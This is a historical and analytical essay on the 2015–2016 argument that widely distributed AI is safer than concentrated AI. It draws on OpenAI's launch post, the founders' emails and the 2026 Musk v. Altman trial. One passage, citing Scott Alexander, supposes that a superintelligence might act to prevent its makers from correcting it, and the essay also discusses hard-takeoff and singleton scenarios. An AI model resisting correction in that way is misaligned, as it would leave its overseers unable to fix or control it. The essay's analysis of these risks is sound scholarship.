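# The 2015–2016 argument that widely distributed AI is safer than concentrated AI

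## The case for widely shared AI, as its authors put it in 2015

The distribution argument is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is safer when many actors have it than when few do, because many actors hold one another in check. It became widely known on 11 December 2015, when a group of Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and machine-learning researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit research company. The founders worried about what a single company or person might do with a powerful AI that nobody else could match, so they proposed making the technology as widely available as possible.

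Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, co-chaired OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever came from Google to direct the research. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Seven more engineers and scientists completed the founding team. Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research committed a total of $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

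In the launch post, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, OpenAI (2015) made its promises about publication in fairly soft terms. The company would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Encouragement is weaker than obligation, and trained models do not appear on the list. Openness, meaning the publication of AI research, source code or trained models so that outsiders can use them, comes in kinds and degrees: a laboratory can publish its papers and keep its code, or publish its code and keep the model that the code produced. (The phrase "open-weight model", common in later debates, refers to a trained model whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run.)

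Other companies were also publishing AI research in 2015. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and released some of their software. He thought they did so partly because the best researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish. OpenAI's founders gave a different reason for sharing, which was that it would make AI safer.

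### One sentence in two wordings

In the sentence that sums up the launch post's politics, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI "should be an extension of individual human wills" and that, "in the spirit of liberty", people should have it broadly and evenly. The sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" on OpenAI's website, but copies from the day of the launch end with "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the post with the earlier ending for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. So did Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, a blog entry time-stamped 11:55 pm on 11 December. The news agency AFP quoted the same ending a day later in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), as did MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder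 AI* and Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*.

The shorter ending was also circulating within days. Bushell-Embling (2015) quoted it on 15 December in *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation*. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) is dated the day of the launch and already has the shorter ending. Either OpenAI changed its text within hours, or the Kurzweil editors later revised their page or misquoted OpenAI. OpenAI most likely dropped the word between 11 and 15 December, but the exact day is uncertain and the reason is unknown.

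The difference matters somewhat, because "safely" meant that sharing AI would have to give way wherever it conflicted with safety. Without the word, the only limit is what can be done. Its deletion is weak evidence of a change of heart, however, because it had been added late. Two drafts of the passage from 8 December, three days before the launch, don't contain it. Both are in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of emails made public through a lawsuit between the two co-chairs. Musk wanted to disseminate AI "as broadly as possible" so that its power would not become "overly concentrated". Altman replied about an hour later that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

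Musk's draft also said that AI should evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". This aim was cut from the published sentence, which refers only to individual wills. The two goals are different, since a billion people who each get what they want from an AI may not end up with a world they would have chosen together. Most of the argument's later difficulties come from this difference.

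(OpenAI removed the same word from a different text years afterwards. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that "safely" had gone from the mission statement in the company's tax filing for 2024. That edit has no bearing on what the founders meant in 2015.)

### AI in 2015, and the vocabulary of the debate

The founders were arguing about machines that did not yet exist. OpenAI described the AI systems of the day as "impressive but narrow". Deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written for the task, had produced excellent results in recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, but little that looked like general intelligence. MIT Technology Review's reporter, who had spent the week of the launch at the field's largest conference, thought that matching even a toddler's intelligence would take much more.

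The worry about future AI owed much to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, might be very hard to control once built. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the dispute, cites the book for the view that control over agents more intelligent than their makers is "difficult if not impossible". It adds that any method of control would have to be enforced worldwide, despite military and commercial incentives. Many researchers disagreed. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, recalled that when Bostrom gave his warning at the TED conference in March 2015, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered that AI would empower people, not exterminate them.

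Bostrom separates two problems that people often blur when they discuss "AI safety". The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good. A well-meaning owner may still have an AI that pursues the wrong goal, and solving the control problem does not protect everyone else from a tyrant whose AI obeys every order.

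In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability too fast for others to catch up or respond. A slow takeoff gives them time to do so. Whoever is ahead during a hard takeoff might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. One possible result is a singleton, a world order under a single coordinated decision-making agency, which could be a dictatorship or a democratic world body. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none dominates. These powers may settle into a balance of power, in which rivals of similar strength deter or contain any aggressor. OpenAI's founders hoped for something like this balance, with individual people among the powers.

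### What Musk and Altman told Steven Levy

The launch post favors spreading AI but doesn't argue that this would be safer. Musk and Altman made that argument in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which the online magazine Backchannel published that month. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted long passages from the interview in *Should AI Be Open?*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 17 December, which was the fullest early criticism of OpenAI's plan.

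Musk told Levy that there were two schools of thought, one in favour of many AIs and one in favour of a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." He also thought it good to tie AI to individual human will as far as possible. In a passage that the electronics magazine Elektor quotes, he imagined each person as "essentially symbiotic with AI", in contrast to a large central intelligence separate from people. He said that email, social media and phone apps already make their users superhuman in a sense, and that users regard them as extensions of themselves. He wanted to steer AI in the same direction.

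Elektor's writer concluded that AI of this kind would be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other. That seems a fair interpretation, and it shows how modest the promised safety was. People do each other a great deal of harm, and the reassurance is that no single person can harm everyone at once.

Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might come to surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said that everyone could use it, rather than, say, "just Google." Anything the group developed would be available to all, a stronger promise than the launch post's encouragement to publish. He conceded that people who repurposed the work would not have to share the result. The commitment to openness therefore bound only the group itself, and a company could build on OpenAI's published work and keep the better version private.

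Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used the software. Musk called it an excellent question and said the founders had debated it "quite a bit". Altman replied that humanity protects itself against people like Dr. Evil because most humans are good and can collectively contain the rest. In the same way, he said, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". If there were only one overwhelmingly powerful AI, and it went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it, there would be "nothing to counteract it".

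Altman's answer to Levy mixes a forecast with a preference. He predicted that a world of many AIs restraining the bad was "far more likely" than a world with a single AI a billion times stronger than anything else. Levy had asked about danger, which Altman addressed only in his next sentence, about how helpless a world with one AI would be. He preferred many AIs because others may then counter a failure, which can't happen when there is only one. He was comparing two risky worlds, and he did not say that the one with many AIs would be safe.

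Altman also offered the same solution to two different problems. One is a failure of control, in which an AI starts acting harmfully by itself, and the other is a political failure, in which Dr. Evil gets hold of an AI. The human analogy fits the political problem quite well, since police forces and armies do restrain criminals. It fits the control problem only if the other AIs stay under control when one does not, and Altman gave no reason to expect this.

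Musk's best-known line from the interview addresses only misuse. He said the best defence against it was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". If everyone has such abilities, no individual or small group can hold what he called "AI superpower". Superpower in this sense means having abilities that others lack, so general access removes it almost by definition. However, general access does not reduce the absolute amount of harm that each user can do.

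Altman and Musk had discussed this argument privately before they made it to a journalist. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the mission would be to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", the distributed version of the future that "seems the safest"; Musk replied, "Agree on all" (*OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*). *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a later account in which the founders discussed over dinner whether a few corporate systems or many independent ones would be safer, and settled on many because competing systems would provide checks and balances. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could restrain any single bad actor, though he added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

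### The premises

Nobody at OpenAI set the argument out step by step. To get from the state of the world in 2015 to the conclusion that widely shared AI is safer, it needs roughly these premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of advanced AI.
2. Left alone, advanced AI will end up with one owner.
3. Publishing research and code spreads the capability.
4. Most users are good, and their AIs will restrain the AIs of the bad.
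5. Defence can match attack.
6. AIs do what their users want.
7. Progress is gradual enough for many to keep pace.

The first two steps give the reason to act. If AI development could be halted, or if AI were going to spread anyway, a project to give it away would have much less point. The remaining steps describe how sharing is supposed to help. Publication puts AI into many hands, and gradual progress keeps those AIs similarly capable. Most users mean well and their AIs obey them, so most AIs behave as decent people would. Because defence can match attack, this majority is enough to contain the others. The steps depend on one another. For example, if AIs do not obey their users, it no longer matters that most users mean well.

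Altman stated only in private the claim that AI cannot be stopped. He opened his correspondence with Musk on the subject in May 2015 by saying that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be kept from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". The founders defended the claim about good users most openly, since it is their entire reply to the Dr. Evil question. The analogy with human society makes it plausible that most people are good, but gives less support to the further assumption that these people's AIs would be working to stop bad actors, since their owners presumably acquired them for other purposes.

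The founders said they would make their work available to everyone and assumed that this would give everyone the capability too. But training or running an advanced AI also requires compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it, which a promise to publish code does not provide.

The argument depends on AI obeying people, which the founders expressed as an aspiration. The launch post said AI "should be" an extension of human wills, and Musk spoke of guiding it in that direction as far as he and his colleagues could. Alexander's main complaint, on Slate Star Codex, was that asking who will use a superintelligence, and for what, presupposes that anyone can use it at all. He gave the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally directed drivers over a cliff after fine engineers had worked on it for years and millions of people had tried it. Google can patch a route planner, but an AI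 more powerful than its makers might act to prevent the patch. Alexander said it would be cause for "tears of joy" if Dr. Evil did manage to keep the first superintelligence under control, because he expected the usual outcome to be so much worse.

The premise that defence can match attack is a reconstruction. Musk used the word "defense", but neither he nor Altman argued that protection against an AI-equipped attacker would be feasible or affordable. The offence–defence balance describes how cheap and effective attack is compared with protection for a given technology. Altman's analogy assumes a favourable balance, because the good majority can contain the bad minority only if greater numbers give it an advantage. If one attacker can do damage that a thousand defenders cannot prevent, a good majority does not help much. Bostrom raised this possibility in his analysis of openness, and the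 founders' failure to address it is probably the largest gap in what they told Levy.

The premise of gradual progress also comes from the critics. Alexander granted that if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it, the world would probably contain many AIs of roughly equal ability, and that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case. He thought the approach would be useless in a hard takeoff, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody "has" the AIs any longer. When an acquaintance sent Musk Alexander's essay in January 2016, Sutskever summarized its argument for his colleagues. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever did not dispute this but replied that OpenAI could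 become less open as advanced AI came nearer, which amounts to accepting that the case for sharing holds only under certain conditions.

The founders constantly warned of a single owner of AI but barely argued that there would be one. Altman forecast that many AIs were far more likely than one dominant AI, which seems to imply that the danger OpenAI existed to prevent was already remote. He may have meant the forecast to hold assuming an organization like OpenAI published its work, but he did not say so. Alexander could not tell whether the founders were imagining one company with AI or several, or whether they had in mind a moderate advantage or a huge one. He observed that Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate computing with Windows, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. The founders were more specific in private. Altman wrote in that first email in May that if AI was going to happen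 anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

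## The fear that Google would control AI

When OpenAI's founders warned about AI being controlled by a few, they were thinking mainly of Google, which had bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) put Google's offer at $650 million in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews. Musk had invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He made a profit on the sale but lost any influence over the company.

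DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had also worried about who would own his work. He used to tell employees that staying independent was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous, but he gave up on independence once large companies began bidding for researchers. Google, for example, won an auction for the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, including Sutskever, at $44 million. Hassabis and his co-founders would sell only if the buyer ruled out military uses and let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, while Google accepted them. Musk knew about at least one of the conditions, because the ethics board first met in a conference room just outside his SpaceX office in August 2015, four months before he became co-chair of a rival.

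### What the founders wrote to each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Altman's first email to Musk on the subject, sent on 25 May 2015. Altman wished that "someone other than Google" would get to AI first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that many of the fifty or so best researchers would join, and that the technology could belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

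In an email on 24 June, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. What to open-source would be a matter for "ongoing conversation". In the same email, Altman wrote that the distributed future "seems the safest". He apparently saw no tension between empowering individuals and having five people decide the unclear cases. Musk agreed to everything that night and didn't mention any tension either.

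In November, Brockman wrote that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk answered that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion.

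In their drafts of the release on 8 December, Musk and Altman each wrote that the power of AI should not be concentrated. Musk told Altman in his covering note that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Opposition to concentrated power was therefore partly a recruiting pitch to people whom Google could pay more. It was probably also sincere, since Altman had expressed the worry about Google in May, when there was no staff to recruit.

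Musk's most alarmed emails came after the launch. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that within two or three years DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would pass 10%, though perhaps not 50%. Three days later, in a discussion of pay for new researchers, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. The phrase could refer to one AI or to one man, but a later email suggests he meant a man. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he was "concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they were too.

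In February 2016 Musk was worrying about who would win, but he described OpenAI's purpose differently when he expected the public to read it. In a statement drafted that April for the columnist Maureen Dowd, he wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

### The quarrel with Larry Page

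Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's origin on 28 April 2026, as the first witness at the trial of his lawsuit in Oakland, California. He had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for abandoning the non-profit mission. He described a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, a story that Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called "oft-told". Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In the version quoted in Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'."

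The two men almost certainly quarrelled. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, place the argument at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. They give a milder version of Page's position, in which he predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity.

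The July date is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim, because by then Altman's proposal for a Manhattan Project was more than a month old and Musk had already agreed to the plan for five trustees. The insult may have hardened his commitment (he later called it "the last straw"), but it cannot have started the project. Musk may have meant an earlier argument with Page, since Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports only that he placed the conversation in 2015. Accounts also differ on how the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party, while Musk testified that Page cut him off for recruiting Sutskever, who did not give Altman his final answer until 11 December.

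The quarrel also fits poorly with the distribution argument. Musk thought Page's future of many competing AIs would be fatal, but five months later he told Levy that having many AIs was probably good. The two views are consistent if the AIs Musk wanted were extensions of people and Page's were not, but then safety depends mostly on human control and less on the number of AIs. The quarrel did give Musk a reason to distrust the head of the leading company. According to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*, Page's remark made Musk worry about Google's advantage.

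### The trial of 2026

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. "There was no counterbalance," he said, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He described his answer as a deduction: "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." He exaggerated Google's position somewhat, since Google was ahead but had rich competitors. The Chinese company Baidu had bid against it for Hinton's group until the end, and Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind.

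Altman testified on 12 May. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote him as saying that OpenAI was started partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. This time he meant Musk, who had insisted on controlling a for-profit subsidiary that the founders discussed in 2017. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, Musk promised to give up control later but would not sign a contract saying so. When his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

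Sutskever, who had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, testified that Musk's demand for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Brockman thought the non-profit mission gave OpenAI the "moral high ground" over rivals such as Google DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. In a January 2018 email to Musk, he had called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". As reported, all three men's testimony on this subject was about who should run the laboratory, and none of them made the argument Altman had put to Levy in 2015, that many AIs would restrain a bad one.

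OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that what Musk ultimately cared about was beating Google, and that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything. Savitt had an obvious interest in presenting Musk this way, but the description fits Musk's February 2016 warning that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)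 reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and that Musk announced an appeal the next day.

So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reports that lawyers for both sides acknowledged this. Other claims and counterclaims remained outstanding after the verdict. A ruling on the merits would have settled little about the distribution argument, because a court can decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, and whether the defendants breached it, without deciding whether AI is safer in many hands.

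### How far to trust the emails and the testimony

The emails are better evidence of what the founders thought in 2015 because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit, but they are not neutral evidence. They are public because the parties produced them in litigation and because OpenAI published some, with redactions, in its own defence in 2024. Whatever the founders said in person or by telephone is missing. Altman was also seeking the support of Musk, who was rich and well known for fearing AI, so he may have named Google partly to win him over.

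Witnesses at the trial spoke under oath and faced cross-examination, but they were recalling events from a decade earlier and had a great deal at stake. KQED's *Are Elon Musk and OpenAI Fighting an AI Arms Race?* (2026) recounts that Microsoft's lawyer made Musk confirm he had founded xAI, his own for-profit AI company, before he sued. Cai and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that lawyers repeatedly attacked the credibility of both Musk and Altman.

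The emails and Musk's testimony conflict on several points. He told the jury he came up with the idea for OpenAI, yet the earliest surviving proposal is Altman's. He also said that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to". But on 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he wrote to Altman that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders, so it seems the founders had not yet decided to make OpenAI the opposite of Google.

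The two kinds of source agree about Google. In February 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had only a small chance of "being a counterweight to Google", and he used nearly the same word in court eight years later. The founders' fear of Google is about as certain as a motive can be, but it is much less certain that they were committed from the start to an open-source non-profit as the remedy.

### A counterweight or a technology without an owner

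Musk's two statements in court describe different remedies. One is a counterweight, a second laboratory strong enough to stop Google from winning alone. The other is dispersal, in which nobody owns the technology because anyone can have it. A counterweight needs money, hardware and the best researchers, and it has reason to keep its discoveries from Google. Dispersal requires a laboratory to publish its discoveries, even though Google can then read them too.

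Altman's Manhattan Project fits the first idea better. It was meant to create "the first general AI", and five people would have had the final say over its use. The original Manhattan Project was a secret effort to get a weapon before an enemy did, so it is a strange model for sharing a technology. OpenAI's later plans also fit the first idea better. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the company needed to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and he hoped for exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up. Exclusive hardware would be of little use to a laboratory whose only aim was for everyone to have the same abilities.

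The conflict became explicit in January 2018, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk about OpenAI's prospects. Karpathy argued that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be "making things worse". Google could copy any advance almost immediately and run it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford, so OpenAI would be helping it "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google. He did not ask how much the same publications were helping everyone else, as he might have if dispersal had been his main concern.

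The founders would probably answer that wide distribution required a non-profit rival. Nobody can give away a technology they don't have, and a company with shareholders is unlikely to give away such a valuable one. So an organization without shareholders had to build it first, or at least be close behind. Altman's June email proposed to create the first general AI and then "use it for individual empowerment". Brockman wrote in March 2016 that OpenAI would give away the benefits of all its research, even if it held back a dangerous technology for a while. This reply explains the emails better than the suspicion that the talk of distribution was only for show.

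It does, however, change where the safety comes from. Until the winner hands the technology over, no crowd of similar AIs exists to restrain it, and everyone else has to trust the winner and its board. The founders were unwilling to extend that trust to DeepMind, which also had an ethics board and whose founders also believed that they were the right people to protect the world. Non-profit status does distinguish the two cases, since it removes the pressure to earn a return. But the emails accuse Hassabis of wanting to rule, not of wanting to make money, and a non-profit can have a ruler too. (A second laboratory might also make the first one hurry, which is a separate objection.)

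Sutskever and Brockman came to see a risk of concentrated control at OpenAI too. In their September 2017 email mentioning Hassabis, they told Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

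## Roots in open-source software, cryptography activism and earlier AI proposals

The idea of making a technology safer by distributing it widely was decades old when Musk and Altman proposed it for AI. Programmers had defended it since the 1980s, cryptographers had used it against the US government in the 1990s, and a few AI researchers had already applied it to machines more intelligent than people.

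How much of this the founders had read is mostly unknown. The best-documented link is to open-source software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. In June 2014 Musk announced that Tesla would not sue people who used its patents in good faith, and he said this was in the spirit of the open-source movement. He wanted more companies to make electric cars, and he thought that a company stays ahead by attracting the best engineers, not by holding patents. OpenAI's promise to share its patents looks like the same policy eighteen months later, and so does Musk's remark to Altman that the launch release was meant to attract talent. For the other lines of thought there is no comparable evidence, only resemblance. (Steven Levy, the journalist who interviewed Musk and Altman, had published *Crypto*, a history of the cryptography activists, in 2001. That tells us what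 Levy knew, not what the founders knew.)

### Many eyes and published ciphers

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, started the free-software movement in the 1980s on the principle that people should be able to study, change and share the software they use. He cared mainly about users' freedom. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) made the best-known argument that openness also makes software more reliable. Siegel (2026), an investor whom Stallman won over after about two years of debate, now defends open AI on grounds similar to Stallman's.

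Raymond had believed that the most important programs had to be built like cathedrals, by a few experts who released nothing before it was ready. He changed his mind because of Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time volunteers around the world were writing over the internet. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, released new versions early and often and took contributions from almost anyone. Raymond compared the result to a "great babbling bazaar" and was shocked that it worked. He then tested the method on his own project, the email program fetchmail. He concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which became known as Linus's law. *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* also gives a longer version, in which a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly characterise almost every problem, with "the fix obvious to someone".

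Raymond also likened open-source projects to "other self-correcting systems of selfish agents", which resembles Altman's picture of humanity keeping its own villains in check, but the correction works differently. Linux volunteers all work on the same program, so one person's repair improves everyone's copy. In Altman's picture, the actors have separate AIs, and correction means that some AIs stop another, against its owner's will if necessary.

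Even for ordinary software, the evidence is mixed. Robert Glass argued in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003) that after the first few reviewers, each additional one finds far fewer new bugs. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers. Publishing the code let people look for errors but did not ensure that they would, and the flaw had been in the public code for about two years.

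A related rule in cryptography dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, set out six principles for military ciphers that could be used over the telegraph. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, which the users could change, had to stay secret. Kerckhoffs did not say that armies should publish their ciphers, but later cryptographers did publish theirs, because a cipher that many experts have failed to break deserves more trust than one that nobody has examined. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST opened a public contest for a new standard cipher and invited the world's cryptographers to attack the entries.

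Part of the argument for publishing ciphers carries over to AI. An AI that is safe only as long as nobody steals its design isn't very safe, and outside experts may well find flaws that its makers have missed. But publishing a cipher is harmless because the key stays secret, and an AI has no equivalent of a key. Anyone with the code, the trained parameters and enough hardware has the AI's capabilities.

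Linus's law has a further limit, because finding a bug helps only if a programmer can fix it and users install the fix. Users of ordinary software install fixes because they want the program to work. With a powerful AI, the first serious fault might leave no chance for a second version, which was Alexander's worry when he compared superintelligence with a route planner. Misuse poses a different problem, because a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install an update that blocks the crime.

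### The cypherpunks and the spread of encryption

The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and cryptographers who began meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992, wanted ordinary people to have encryption that governments could not break. At the founding meeting that September, Timothy May read out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he had written in 1988. He predicted that people would soon be able to trade and communicate in complete anonymity, and that faster computers would make this "essentially unstoppable" within ten years. He expected the state to object on grounds of national security, drug dealing and tax evasion. He conceded that many of these concerns would be valid and foresaw "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but he did not think such concerns would halt the spread of anonymous trade and communication.

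In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) turned this forecast into a plan. He wrote that people should not expect governments, corporations or other "large, faceless organizations" to grant them privacy voluntarily, so cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away worldwide. He did not much care whether others approved, because "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down" and laws against cryptography stop at a nation's border.

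Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991, was already a test case. It let anyone with a personal computer encrypt their email. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Copies of PGP soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, so restricting its export would have meant treating a book as a munition. The Clinton administration's own proposal, the Clipper chip of 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while giving the authorities a way to obtain the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

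Hughes was right that nobody could recall the copies, but their dispersal was only one reason the government gave way. Software companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, online shopping needed encryption, and some judges had begun to treat source code as protected speech. The country's own industry opposed the export ban, so it was probably going to fall at some point.

A trained model, like a cipher, stays in circulation once thousands of people have downloaded it. This supports the founders' belief that prohibition would fail, but it also limits Sutskever's plan to become less open later, because OpenAI could not take back what it had already released.

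The cypherpunks' reasons for favouring dispersal are harder to apply to AI. Encryption mainly protects its user. Hughes called it "fundamentally a private act", one that removes information from the public realm. Encryption also favours the defender, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. AI has no such built-in bias towards protection, since the same system may find a security flaw in a neighbour's computer as readily as in its owner's.

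Altman promised that if AI were widely distributed, well-meaning users would restrain the bad ones. The cypherpunks made no such promise about encryption. May thought that criminals would use it too and that the world would have to put up with them. PGP shielded each user from everyone else, including a well-meaning majority, whereas Altman's argument needed that majority to be able to stop a bad actor. The cypherpunks were closer to Musk, who wanted AI tied to individual people and feared a large central intelligence, much as Hughes feared faceless organisations.

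The cypherpunks had friends among people who thought about superhuman machines. In November 1993, May (1993) told the Extropians, an early group of enthusiasts for transforming humanity through technology, that some of them expected strong cryptography to make the state's power decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly". Ideas about cryptography and superhuman machines were therefore circulating among the same people more than twenty years before OpenAI was founded, though this is no evidence that its founders picked them up there.

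### Building defences or giving technologies up

Unlike the cypherpunks, writers on nanotechnology worried about a tool that could kill everyone. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If these replicators escaped or an aggressor released them, they might destroy the living world. Drexler thought that suppressing the research would fail because somebody else would continue it, a point Altman also made at the start of his correspondence with Musk. Drexler instead proposed "active shields", defensive machines spread through the environment that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, roughly as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

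Drexler feared that the first state to master the technology could quickly gain decisive military strength, so he wanted the democracies to stay ahead and to prepare defences before the threat arrived. For wider use he proposed restricted machines and sealed laboratories, in which people could experiment without letting anything out, rather than unrestricted access. His plan is closer to relying on a trusted leader with safeguards than to Musk's idea of empowering as many people as possible.

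Other writers in the field doubted that rivalry would produce stability. A scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has Japan, Europe and the United States racing for the lead, partly through secret military programmes, while strategists play out nanotechnology wars and "come away shaken". The IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from 2005, considers whether wide proliferation would lead to a balance of power like the Cold War's and answers "Not likely". Countries that could make all their own goods would have less reason to stay on good terms, and each could cheaply stockpile enormous numbers of weapons. If that is right, spreading a capability is not enough to create a balance of power, which also depends on what the capability can do and what else restrains the parties.

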